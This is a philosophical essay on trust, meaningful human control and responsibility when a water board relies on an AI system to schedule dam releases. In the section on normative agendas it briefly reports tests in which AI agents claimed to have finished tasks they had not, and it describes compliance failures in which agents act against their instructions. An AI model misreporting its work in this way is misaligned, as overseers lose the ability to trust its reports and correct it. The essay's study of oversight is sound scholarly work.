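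Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This goes too far for the water board, whose engineers can check some of the reasons, such as a claim about how much water a gate can pass. But if the members can't check any of the reasons, they should not treat them as evidence that the system is an expert.

Other experts' agreement is also less useful than it looks. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Agreement among copies of one AI model may also be weak evidence, since the copies share blind spots.

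AI systems may be easier to appraise than people. An examiner can watch a surgeon perform only a limited number of operations, but she can test an AI system on ten thousand past days of river data and repeat the test whenever she likes. However, her appraisal may not apply once the supplier updates the model, and she needs some way to recognise a failure. She can use the river's records to do this for ordinary days, but for two-hundred-year floods she, like the board, has mostly simulations.

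The members can investigate interests and biases without knowing any hydrology. The firm selling the AI system has a financial interest in it and may also have decided what its training rewarded, even though the system itself has no stake in a power company and, as Lange notes, works without economic pressures. The members can ask what the training rewarded, who tested the system and who bears the loss if it fails, and they can usually understand the answers.

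Track records are the source that carries over best. Goldman observes that a novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse, but she can look up on the predicted day and see whether it happens. The gauges in case A provide the same kind of check.

### What a track record supports

We can work out how much a clean record should reassure the board. Suppose a system has completed n trials without a failure, and that each trial independently has the same chance p of failing. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean record.

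The table applies this to the water board, using the exact formula because the rule of 3/n is inaccurate for small n.

| Record without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Average time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 365 daily releases | 0.82% | 1 year |
| 3,650 daily releases | 0.082% | 10 years |
| 1 two-hundred-year flood | 95% | 200 years |
| 10 two-hundred-year floods | 26% | 2,000 years |
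| 29 two-hundred-year floods | 9.8% | 5,800 years |

Even after a year of good releases, there could be about three bad ones in the next year. The board could accept that risk if a bad release usually wastes a little hydropower and the engineers can correct it the next day, but not if each one might flood a street.

The limit for case A is also somewhat optimistic, because neighbouring days are not independent. A dry month may test the system about as much as a single dry day. If each week counted as one trial, a year without failures would only show that the failure rate is below 5.6 per cent a week.

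In case B the board will probably have no relevant record, because there is a 95 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a two-hundred-year flood. With no trials, the calculation puts no limit on the failure rate. Even if the flood comes and the schedule handles it perfectly, the true failure rate could easily be one in two. A clean record in ordinary years does rule out some bad schedules, such as one that empties a reservoir every August, but those aren't the ones the board fears most.

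The board could look for records from other rivers. If 500 similar dams used the same system, they would together have about 2.5 two-hundred-year floods a year, and would reach 29 in under twelve years. This would be much better evidence, provided the dams really were similar and the floods independent. Neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storm, so the number of independent trials might be far smaller. Other boards would also have to adopt the system before it had a record.

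Simulation provides plenty of trials. After 3,000 simulated floods without a failure, the board could be confident that the schedule fails in fewer than one in a thousand floods of the kind simulated. But if the simulation is wrong about how fast the river rises, it is wrong in every run, and more runs won't reveal the error.

Lack and colleagues describe a fallacy of composition in which people take strong performance on a narrow task as a sign of broad competence. Their example is a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans, which people may then trust to detect rarer diseases. A member who uses the excellent record from case A as evidence about case B makes the same sort of inference. The inference is more reasonable about a human engineer, whose success at one task often draws on abilities she also uses in others. With an AI system, we usually know less about which abilities go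 together.

She may still believe, on balance, that the schedule is good, but that doesn't settle how she should vote. Placani cites Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't act on that belief until he has checked, because so much depends on his being right. The member could reasonably treat the schedule the same way, but unlike the man with the ladder, she may have no adequate way to check.

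Trust is easier to justify in case C, where the schedule comes with a machine-checked proof, because people can test the proof checker on as many other proofs as they like, including faulty ones. In case D, the farmer and the birdwatcher might count different outcomes as failures, so they would judge the same system's track record differently. Deferring to a system about which outcomes matter would also be moral deference, which many people find harder to accept than deference about facts.

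### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

People who trust something rarely go through evidence like this each time they rely on it. In "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that trusting something, in one important sense, means no longer questioning it. A climber who trusts her rope puts her weight on it and thinks about the next hold. We can trust objects this way as well as people, which helps explain why someone might feel betrayed when her rope breaks or her phone loses her notes.

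Nguyen thinks that we do this because our minds are limited and need outside help. When we stop questioning something, we can bring it into our own agency, so that it works for us much as our memory or our legs do. A person who constantly doubted her memory could hardly carry out a plan. Similarly, a dam operator who trusts the daily recommendations can give her attention to the broken fence by the spillway, and the system has become part of how she runs the dam. If Nguyen is right, relying on outputs that we don't evaluate can increase our agency.

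Someone who has stopped questioning a system will be slow to notice when it fails. Nguyen accepts that this kind of trust makes us vulnerable and that we can give it too easily. A user can't watch for the four warning signs in Lange's rule while taking the system for granted, but she can do the two at different times. A climber can inspect her rope before the climb and forget about it on the way up. The operator can follow the morning's recommendation without questioning it if a colleague compares the month's releases with the gauges. With that check, the board's acceptance of the arrangement still depends on how well it works.

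The board can't properly check the thirty-year schedule before relying on it. Its members could still stop questioning the schedule, and in ordinary years this would feel much the same as their well-founded trust in the daily releases.

Even when trust is well founded, choosing an authority gives the board less control than evaluating the schedule would. Suppose two systems have equally good records, and one would keep the upper reservoir fuller and the other the lower. The board's choice between them decides which reservoir is fuller, but members who know only the records can't tell which system would give the result they want. They can use the records to choose a system that usually produces good schedules. If they also care how much water is in the lower reservoir in August, they need another way to make the schedule reflect that preference.

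## Control by setting purposes and limits in advance

The board could tell the system how much water it wants in the lower reservoir in August before the system starts planning. Like the householder with her thermostat, the board would then have chosen a number that the result depends on. If a board can control its dams this way, people can exercise agency through outputs they never judge or accept one by one, as long as those outputs depend on their purposes.

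### Tracking and tracing

The best-known theory of this kind of control came out of a debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had explained in detail what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) did so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by extending Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. They treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and set two necessary conditions for people to control it.

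The first condition, tracking, is that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose you are watching Federer lead Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leave the room. It starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match and turn off the television, sure that he has won. He does win this year's match, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

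A system can likewise produce good results without tracking what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. If every large flood in a planning system's data followed the spring snowmelt, the system might leave room for floods only in spring. Its schedule would work well until a large storm came in October. So the system has to track the relevant facts about the world as well as people's reasons.

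The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. A water board would have this problem if its supplier knew that nobody had tested the system on large floods, while the board's members accepted responsibility for it, believing that somebody had.

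Neither condition requires anyone to evaluate single outputs. Tracking depends on how the system would behave, so it can hold even if the members could not tell a good schedule from a bad one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control a weapon by deciding in advance where and how to use it, without deciding on each attack shortly before it happens. Wood (2025) also argues that operational limits can keep control and responsibility clear if people set them before a weapon chooses its targets. Control does not guarantee good results, since a commander can fully control a weapon and use it for an unlawful attack.

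However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track people's reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", so somebody needs evidence that it does. The board can get some by asking for one schedule that puts flood safety before hydropower and another that does the opposite, then comparing them. If the first keeps the reservoirs lower in the flood season, the system has responded in the right direction, and the members can see this without being able to judge either schedule. But they can't see whether it has responded enough. If the upper reservoir is safe only when it is at most 70 per cent full, a system that lowers it from 95 to 90 per cent will pass the test, but the town may still flood.

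### Near and distant reasons

People usually act for several reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order these reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. A driver's immediate intention to steer is a proximal reason, and her plan to get home safely is a distal one. Distal reasons are usually more complex and affect what happens only through proximal ones. Laws and social values are even more distal, so a car may have to track legislators' reasons as well as its driver's.

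This distinction draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For Bratman, intentions about the future are typically parts of larger plans, which help people coordinate what they do over time and with each other. Such intentions control behaviour and resist reconsideration to some extent. They also lead a person to work out how to carry them out and to keep her other intentions consistent with them. Someone who intends to move house on Saturday does not reconsider every morning. She hires a van and turns down an invitation to lunch that day.

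People often carry out a plan without forming intentions about each step. As Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe, we take a train to be somewhere at a certain time, but we can't choose its route or speed. A board could similarly intend to protect the town without intending any particular water level in March. But on Bratman's account, plans also help people notice conflicts between their intentions, and the board would lose some of this benefit. A woman who hires her own van will notice that its two seats are too few for her and the two friends she has promised lifts. Board members who don't understand their schedule may not notice that it conflicts with their plan to let a new town draw water from the upper reservoir.

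Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have a related worry about older engineering theories of control, on which a car might count as under a driver's control just because it responds to her general plan. They think her plan could then pass through processes she neither understands nor controls, leaving her holding "very loose reins". They want stronger conditions for control, but don't think these always require more human intervention.

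Their main example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his near reasons. It did not respond to his more distant intention to arrive safely, because its sensors missed the lorry and it could not detect that he was unready to take over. A more capable system might have slowed to a stop when he ignored its warnings. More automation can therefore give people more control if it makes a system respond to the reasons that matter. A dam operator who moves every gate herself may have less control over flooding than an operator whose system responds to a storm she hasn't noticed.

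The reasons that a system tracks may also belong to someone other than its user. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a tired man, John, who passes a wrecked car on his way home and wants to drive on. His car pulls over against his will because it prioritizes the legal duty to help. They don't recommend such cars, and they say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. John noticed when the steering wheel went loose in his hands, but a board might not notice if its system put its supplier's interests first.

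### Which reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is one that a person acts on, and a normative reason is something that really counts in favour of an action. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

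Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. The theory gets much of its appeal from accounts of personal responsibility, which hold that a severely manipulated person does not control what she does. Her own beliefs and desires still cause her actions, so she must lack control because she fails to respond to the good reasons she has. If the same standard applies to systems, responding to whatever motivates their users is not enough.

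Suppose the members want the upper reservoir full because they believe the dam wall is sound, but it has cracked. A system that tracked their motivating reasons would fill the reservoir, while one that tracked their normative reasons would keep it low, and they would surely prefer the second. But the more a system corrects people, the less the outcome depends on what they decide, and that dependence gives them control. Correcting their mistake about the wall seems acceptable, because the members still want to protect the town. It would be more troubling if the system corrected their view of how much a marsh is worth.

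The normative reading also creates a problem that Veluwenkamp raises himself. On many versions of consequentialism, normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for everybody. If it would be better for the town to stay dry, the board, the supplier and a passing cyclist all have a reason to keep it dry. A system that tracks this reason tracks the reasons of all three, so we can't use tracking to determine who controls the system or who is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp concludes that the theory is incompatible with such views if tracking is to play an important part in deciding who is responsible.

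Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that some reasons belong to people because of their roles. A board member has a duty to protect the town because she sits on the board, and the cyclist has no such duty, even if they both have a general reason to want the town safe. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody has a suitable role. The theory suits water boards well, because they exist to carry out such duties.

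Roles don't always settle what to do, though. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that tracking and tracing are both harder to achieve when reasons leave a choice open. In case D, where the schedule takes water from farms to preserve wetlands, two schedules might respect all of the board's duties but divide the water differently. A system could respond to all of the board's reasons and still have to choose between the schedules, and its choice would not depend on any of those reasons. If nobody on the board realised that the system had made a choice, no person would properly understand what it was doing.

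### Writing an agenda

Baum and colleagues give the fullest recent account of how people could set purposes in advance. They consider AI agents that take many small actions. Approving each one would remove the benefit of using an agent, but reviewing only the overall pattern might reveal a harm too late. Their answer starts from Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans a task, teaches it to a machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns for next time. Monitoring becomes harder as automation increases, so the supervisor has to do more of the work before and after the machine runs.

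In an example from Baum and colleagues, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that sorts her messages, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. A human secretary would learn what matters to her by working there, and she could ask him whether he saw why something was important. She can't rely on this with an AI agent, so before it starts, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the conditions under which it may act for her. The table illustrates the four kinds of content in an agenda.

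| Content | AI secretary | Dams |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and their priority | Handle routine messages and keep her time free for research | Protect the town first, then supply water, then generate power |
| Boundaries on what the agent may do | Never forward unpublished manuscripts | Never fill the upper reservoir above 70% in the flood season |
| Considerations for cases that the rules don't settle | Students depend on her supervision | Farmers need early warning of a dry summer |
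| Triggers for asking a person | A kind of request it hasn't met before | Two gauges that disagree |

The agenda should state reasons as well as rules, because nobody can list every exception. For instance, the secretary may normally decline journalists, but not one who is an old collaborator.

The agenda also does not have to be complete at the start, because the head of the group can repeatedly let the agent run, inspect the results, and revise the agenda. In a typical week, the secretary has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head had never written down that supervision should often come first, and she realises how much she cares about it only when she sees this pattern.

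This is a specification failure, in which the agenda omits something important or states it badly. Baum and colleagues describe three other kinds. In a translation failure, the agenda is adequate but the system's design cannot put it into a form the agent can use. In a compliance failure, the agent acts against an agenda it could have followed. In an inspection failure, nobody reads the record properly, or the record lacks what a reader would need. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. Such a report can hide a compliance failure from anyone who inspects only the reports.

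A machine-checked proof, as in case C, can rule out some compliance failures if the assumptions of its model hold, but it can't rule out a specification failure, because the board may have asked for proof of the wrong property.

### A limit that an engineer can check

A limit is sometimes much easier for people to evaluate than a schedule. Suppose the upper reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres, and the board forbids the system to fill it above 70 per cent in the flood season. At least 30 million cubic metres will then be free when a flood begins. If the flood brings in 1,500 cubic metres a second and the gates can safely release 500, the reservoir gains 3.6 million cubic metres an hour, so 30 million cubic metres of free space lasts just over eight hours.

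An engineer can do this calculation on paper without knowing how the system plans, although she has to estimate how long the flood will last. A six-hour flood would need 21.6 million cubic metres and fit, but a ten-hour flood would need 36 million and would not. If her estimates are right, her answer holds for every schedule that respects the limit and opens the gates as assumed. So even in case B, the thirty-year schedule, the board can have some real control over what happens in a large flood.

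The limit can also exclude good schedules. A schedule that kept the reservoir 90 per cent full and emptied it before each storm might be just as safe and leave more water for dry summers. The members can't distinguish that schedule from a dangerous one, so their limit excludes both. They gain control but give up some of what a better planner could do for them. That trade is probably worthwhile to protect a town, but it may not be if the worst outcome is a small loss of hydropower.

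People also have to think of the right limits. The board might allow each of its two dams to release up to 500 cubic metres a second, when the channel through the town can carry only 800. The system could respect both limits and still flood the town by releasing the maximum from both dams at once. A limit on the total release would prevent this, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Manheim and Homewood hold that control in advance is enough without human oversight only if people have formally described all the relevant systems and scenarios. Engineers do this routinely for fuel-injection pumps, but it would be far harder for a river over thirty years.

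Changing the surroundings can make the task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists, and a board could widen the channel so that more schedules are safe. The board could also tell the system to call an engineer whenever the inflow exceeds anything on record, but the engineer would have to decide within hours, during a kind of flood she had never seen. Baum and colleagues accept that some luck remains, because an agenda may not cover the case that arises.

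### Inspecting whole courses of action

The main difficulty with this approach is that inspection also requires evaluation. The head of the research group no longer judges each of the secretary's decisions, but she has to tell good courses of action from bad ones. This can be easier than judging single outputs, because a pattern of decisions can reveal a fault that she couldn't find in any one of them. Suppose the secretary should decline about 20 per cent of students' requests but actually declines 40 per cent. After ten requests, the head would expect to see four refusals, but if the requests are independent, a secretary with the right rate would refuse at least four about one time in eight. After a hundred requests, she would expect forty refusals, and a secretary with the right rate would reach that number less than once in 100,000 times.

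A board in case B doesn't have this advantage, because it has one schedule and the fault it fears most would appear only in a large flood. Its engineers can inspect each year's record to see whether the system stayed within its limits and whether it wasted water. They can also give the system invented gauge readings in a simulation to see whether it calls for help. But they can't tell from an ordinary year's record whether 70 per cent was a safe limit. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that reviews of past errors work only if the reviewers can identify what happened.

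Inspection could even make the agenda worse. After ten years without a large flood, the inspectors would have seen a lot of unused space in the reservoir and heard many complaints about dry summers. They might reasonably conclude that the limit was too strict and raise it to 80 per cent. That would leave 20 million cubic metres free, which is too little for the six-hour flood. Each revision would respond to real experience, but almost all of it from ordinary weather.

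Baum and colleagues discuss the objection that their approach creates an illusion of control. An organisation could write agendas and file inspection reports to satisfy a requirement such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act without changing what its system does. They reply that an agenda containing reasons differs from a checklist, that reading whole courses of action differs from keeping records, and that the person in charge remains answerable whether or not she followed the procedure. They accept that these features can't prevent the illusion, but claim that each makes it possible to identify.

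This is plausible for the secretary, because a student who can't get a meeting may complain and expose a careless inspection. In case B, a careful inspector and a careless one could write much the same report on how well the schedule protects against floods, since most years would have no flood and therefore no failure. An outsider would find it hard to tell which inspector had exercised any control.

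Baum and colleagues also say that people must be able to read the records, so a system that produces a million justifications nobody can get through is unacceptable. If an organisation can't meet these conditions, it should defer using the system, and they think the evidence suggests that current agents don't yet meet them. However, a water board that deferred using the system would still have to operate its dams. It would have to go back to its old schedule, which may not have been tested in a large flood either. The board would have a good reason to prefer the old schedule if its engineers wrote it and can explain it. Otherwise it would only be exchanging one untested schedule for another.

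### Purposes that the members don't share

Setting purposes in advance works better in case D, because the engineers can forecast the effects. The members might require that no farm lose more than a fifth of its water in any year, and that the marsh stay wet until the end of June in at least four years out of five. They can check the forecasts against these requirements without understanding how the system meets them. A member who sees the marsh dry out in May may realize she cares about it more than she thought, and propose a stricter rule.

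If the members write only that the system should "balance farms and wetlands fairly", the system will have to choose the balance itself, though the agenda will make the choice look like the members' own. They could tell it to show them several schedules, with the crops and marsh each would preserve, whenever their stated reasons don't settle the choice. The members would then make the decision, provided the system recognised that their reasons didn't settle it. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues (2025) in which language models did well on neatly presented ethical cases but struggled to find the morally relevant features among distracting details.

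Inspection would not make the water board's members agree, since they count different outcomes as failures. Baum and colleagues expect reasonable people to write different agendas, but they do not extend their account to cases in which several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. Both conditions apply to a water board. Its members can still vote for a compromise and give it to the system. But if each member thinks the compromise is second best, the system could track the board's agenda perfectly without tracking any member's own view of how to share the water.

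## Whose act it is, and who answers for it

A board that writes an agenda has at least told the system what it wants. Suppose instead that the board puts a manager in charge of the dams, and she orders the AI system to do whatever is best for the valley. That summer it raises and lowers the upper reservoir by about thirty centimetres every week. The falling water strands mosquito larvae on the banks, which prevents a fever that would have killed forty people over the next ten years. The manager couldn't have predicted this, and she will never find out, because nobody investigates an outbreak that doesn't happen. She got what she asked for, but it is much less clear that preventing the fever was her act.

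### Acting through someone else

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes calls a person who acts on another's authority the actor, and the person who owns the action the author. If an ambassador signs a treaty that his king authorised, the treaty binds the king as if he had signed it himself, but it doesn't bind him if the ambassador exceeded his authority. Hobbes adds that people who give a representative authority "without stint" own everything he does, while people who set limits own only what they commissioned.

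By this rule, the manager's vague order makes her the author of more than a careful agenda would have. That is odd if authorship is supposed to measure agency, because she decided less. The rule better suits Hobbes's purpose, which was to explain why subjects must accept their sovereign's acts as their own. For that, he did not need to show that the subjects had brought about what they intended.

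*Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017), following a 2014 article, analyses the same relation in more detail. On this account, what a proxy does counts as another party's act because people have given the proxy a recognised role. In the simplest case, a group picks a spokesperson and gives her a message. When she delivers it to an audience that knows she is speaking for the group, the group has announced something. Proxies can appoint further proxies. The valley's voters elect the board, the board appoints the manager, and she sets the system to work. A member who joins the board later authorises the arrangement by taking her seat, much as people accept contracts without reading the small print.

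The table compares what Ludwig requires of a proxy with what the system at the dams can offer.

| Requirement | The system at the dams |
|---|---|
| The party it acts for has authorised it | Met, if the board allowed the manager to delegate |
| The people it deals with recognise the arrangement | Met, if farmers and power companies treat its notices as the board's |
| Only some of what it does counts as acting in the role | Barely met, because the order sets almost no limits |
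| It accepts the role | Doubtful, even if it produces a sentence saying that it does |
| It exercises its own agency in the role | Disputed, since it would have to act intentionally |

The board may not need a proxy, though. Ludwig also describes objects, such as banknotes and royal seals, that have a function because people accept that they have it. The objects themselves don't have to accept anything. The board could resolve that any schedule the system files on a Monday is the board's schedule for that week. The schedule would then officially be the board's, whether or not the system is an agent.

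Who gives the authority also matters. Ludwig says that when a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's assets, the guardian acts in the child's name but is not the child's proxy, because the child never authorised her. If she sells the child's shares, we don't say that the child sold them. Similarly, if a ministry installed the system over the board's objections, the system's releases might be official acts in the board's name but not the board's own.

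Even full authorisation doesn't make everything done on the manager's behalf her intentional act. In Ludwig's example, I give someone a power of attorney to invest my money as she thinks best. I count as buying and selling the shares she trades, but I don't intentionally buy those particular shares, because I only intend to handle my investments through her. Likewise, the manager intentionally has the dams run for the good of the valley, but she doesn't intentionally raise or lower the reservoir.

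Preventing a fever is even less her act, because it isn't an official act, and no resolution can make it true that the board prevented one. She is the agent of the prevention only in the weak sense that a person is an agent of whatever her actions cause, as the woman who turned on a light and unknowingly alerted a burglar was an agent of alerting him.

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, argues that AI extends human action rather than standing apart from it, because algorithms carry out purposes that come from people. On this view, what happens at the reservoir is part of the manager's own action because it serves her purpose, so she does not need a proxy.

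This is plausible when the purpose is specific, such as translating a letter. But almost any good outcome would serve the purpose of doing what is best for the valley, so that purpose hardly connects her to this particular outcome. Noller also says that the data AI systems learn from carry the purposes of the people who produced them. If so, the system may have extended her agency less than that of some epidemiologists, who wanted to stop fevers and knew how water levels affect mosquitoes.

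### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's *Intention* helps explain what the manager lacks. Anscombe holds that people have "practical knowledge" of their own intentional actions, which means they know what they are doing without observing it. A woman signing her name with her eyes shut, for example, knows what she is writing. Anscombe uses a phrase from Aquinas to describe such knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", whereas an onlooker's knowledge comes from what he sees.

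Her example is a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if both say "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the man's mistake is in what he did.

Another of Anscombe's examples is even closer to the dams. Someone directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports. Anscombe counts his knowledge of what is being built as practical knowledge, but she says that he must decide everything in the right sequence and that his imagination would have to be superhuman. The manager also gives an order, but she decides almost nothing.

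A board that adopts the thirty-year schedule (case B) is somewhere between them. Anscombe's man at the pump could give every step from moving his arm to poisoning the household. The board members know the first step of their own series, adopting the schedule, and the last, protecting the town. They can also read out that the upper reservoir will be 62 per cent full in March, but if asked why, they can say only that the figure is part of a schedule that protects the town. If the schedule also deprives a side channel of water and nobody has noticed, they will have to reply that they didn't know they were doing that, so by Anscombe's test they are not doing it intentionally.

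The members could reply that they do know what they are doing, because they are protecting the valley. General descriptions like this are often good enough. A couple can truly say that they are having a house built without knowing where the joists go. These descriptions are useful because some results would contradict them. If the builder puts up a garage, the couple will see that something has gone wrong, and if the town floods, the members will see that they failed to protect it. But if the manager says she is "doing whatever is best", she can't tell whether the result matches that description, because she doesn't know what is best.

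The question remains whether the members know that they are protecting the valley or only hope so. Davidson thought that intentional action doesn't always require such knowledge. In his example, a man presses hard on a form to make ten carbon copies and doesn't know whether he is succeeding. If the tenth copy comes out legible, he has made it intentionally. By that standard, the members could protect the valley intentionally without knowing it, as long as they were trying to and didn't succeed by a fluke. A follower of Anscombe might answer that the man can lift the sheets, check the tenth copy and go over it again, whereas the members in case B can't check whether they have succeeded until the flood comes.

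Even by Davidson's more generous standard, the manager didn't intentionally prevent a fever, because she never tried to. She did try to do what was best for the valley, and what happened fits that description. So we can say that she intentionally did some good, but we could say the same if the system had repaired a bridge instead.

*Conceptualizing Agency*, a 2025 workshop paper by Zhang and Varshney, applies the idea of practical knowledge to AI tools. It describes a man who draws a robot and has an AI tool fill in its arm. When somebody asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can say only that the tool did it. If he had used watercolour, he could have explained even an unpredictable bleed in terms of his technique. Zhang and Varshney conclude that using the tool reduces his practical knowledge and therefore his agency.

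Zhang and Varshney acknowledge that working with other people can reduce a person's agency too. A sailor hauling on a rope in a storm may not know the plan, but he can defer to the captain, who does. They take this idea from Laurence, who holds that some suitably placed member of a group must know without observation what the group is doing. They argue that an AI system can't take the captain's place, however well it models people's minds, because it isn't conscious and can't recognise us as fellow subjects who give and receive reasons.

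This argument depends on a claim about consciousness that Zhang and Varshney mostly assert, and that may matter less than they think. The sailor benefits from the captain's knowledge because the captain can tell him what the rope is for. If the system told the manager, correctly and clearly, that moving the water strands mosquito larvae, she would know why the water was being moved, whether or not the system was conscious. This summer she would know it only as an onlooker. But next summer she could order the system to strand the larvae, and she would then be preventing the fever intentionally. Zhang and Varshney are right that such explanations can fail. They cite Selbst and Barocas, who point out that even a system whose workings we can inspect may not operate on grounds that make sense to us.

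### Blame that fits nobody, and blame that falls on the wrong person

Now suppose that the weekly change in level under the same order loosens a bank, and a landslip kills a man out walking. The manager gave the order in good faith, and nobody could have foreseen the landslip.

Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" (2004) that we can justly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she knows enough about it and has enough control over it. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

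In practice, people usually find somebody to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, and this protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators who misread the situation took much of the blame.

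At the dam, this person would probably be the engineer on duty. She had a stop button, and after the landslip it would be easy to say she should have pressed it. Matthias asked who deserves blame and Elish asked who gets it, so both could be right about her.

### Having to answer without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. Responsibility here means answerability: others can properly ask a person to give her reasons and respond for what happened. Kiener holds that a person is answerable if she caused the harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not careless. Kiener calls this strict answerability, and first set it out in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024).

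In the central example, which comes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Like every driver, he had an obligation to avoid collisions, and he caused this one. If he called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him, we would find him callous. Kiener thinks the child's parents may demand an answer from him, and that a short one may be enough. He might tell them how careful he had been, acknowledge his part and say how sorry he is.

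To support this, Kiener draws on John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't vanish when we fail to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today still has a reason to do the next best thing, which may be to go tomorrow or at least to apologise. For the lorry driver, answering the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes. The parents can ask the driver whether he took enough care, which they can't ask a witness. This counts against the objection that he owes them only compassion, since any decent witness owes them that too.

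David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people can answer only for what reflects their judgement. If the driver's judgement was faultless, he has nothing to revise and so nothing to answer for. Shoemaker adds that a person must have had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the driver had none when the child ran out. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the driver had an earlier opportunity. He could check his brakes and keep his speed down, and these precautions were responses to the reasons against hitting anyone.

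By the same reasoning, the manager is answerable for the landslip. She set the system to work, she was in charge of dams that can kill people, and she had a chance to take precautions before she gave the order. Others had that chance too. In one of Kiener's examples, the software in a self-driving car mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused this. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too.

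This offers the duty engineer at the dam some protection. She may have to explain what she did, but so must the manager and the supplier, and neither can avoid doing so by blaming her. But the protection is incomplete. Kiener suggests that it may be right to approach the people with the greater responsibility first, but how much each person's causal contribution counts depends on which theory of causation we accept. Meanwhile, the dead man's family will probably turn to whoever is easiest to find, and that may well be the engineer.

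It is also unclear how a board can give its reasons when its members voted for different ones. Garcia-Godinez (2026) proposes a framework in which proxies and those they act for, including states and companies, share responsibility based on their intentional participation. If the system doesn't participate intentionally, such a framework would leave the people in the chain of authorisation to answer for what it did.

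### Whether answering restores agency

Kiener's condition applies only to harm, so under it the manager has nothing to answer for when the fever doesn't come. We could extend the condition so that she may also answer for good results, but this wouldn't give her agency over them. The lorry driver exercised agency in driving but not in hitting the child, which was the opposite of what he was trying to do, yet he is answerable for the collision. Since a person can be answerable for an outcome over which she had no agency, making the manager answerable for an outcome can't show that she had agency over it.

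It also can't supply the practical knowledge she lacks. After the landslip she can explain why she relied on the system and what she knew about its record, but not what good she saw in moving the reservoir every week, because she saw none. Kiener says an answer needn't include a sophisticated account of what happened. This is reasonable, since people could otherwise avoid having to answer by understanding less. But it means she can give a good answer and still not know what the system was doing.

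Answerability does more for her agency before anything happens. If she expects to face the family of anyone the dams kill, she has a strong reason to take precautions that she can intend and understand. She might ask a geologist to inspect the banks and then limit the weekly change to ten centimetres. She would then be controlling something, but her agency would come from the precautions, and these could also do harm. A change of ten centimetres might be too small to kill the larvae, and she would never know that her limit had allowed the fever.

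A person can also volunteer to answer for what an AI system does. Kiener (2025), a book on moral responsibility and AI, describes taking responsibility as a normative power, meaning that people can change what they owe by choosing to. If a manager announced that she would answer for whatever the system did, people in the valley would have somebody to ask. This is valuable and takes some courage, but it would not give her any more influence over the system, just as promising to pay for everything my neighbour's dog breaks would not give me any more influence over the dog.

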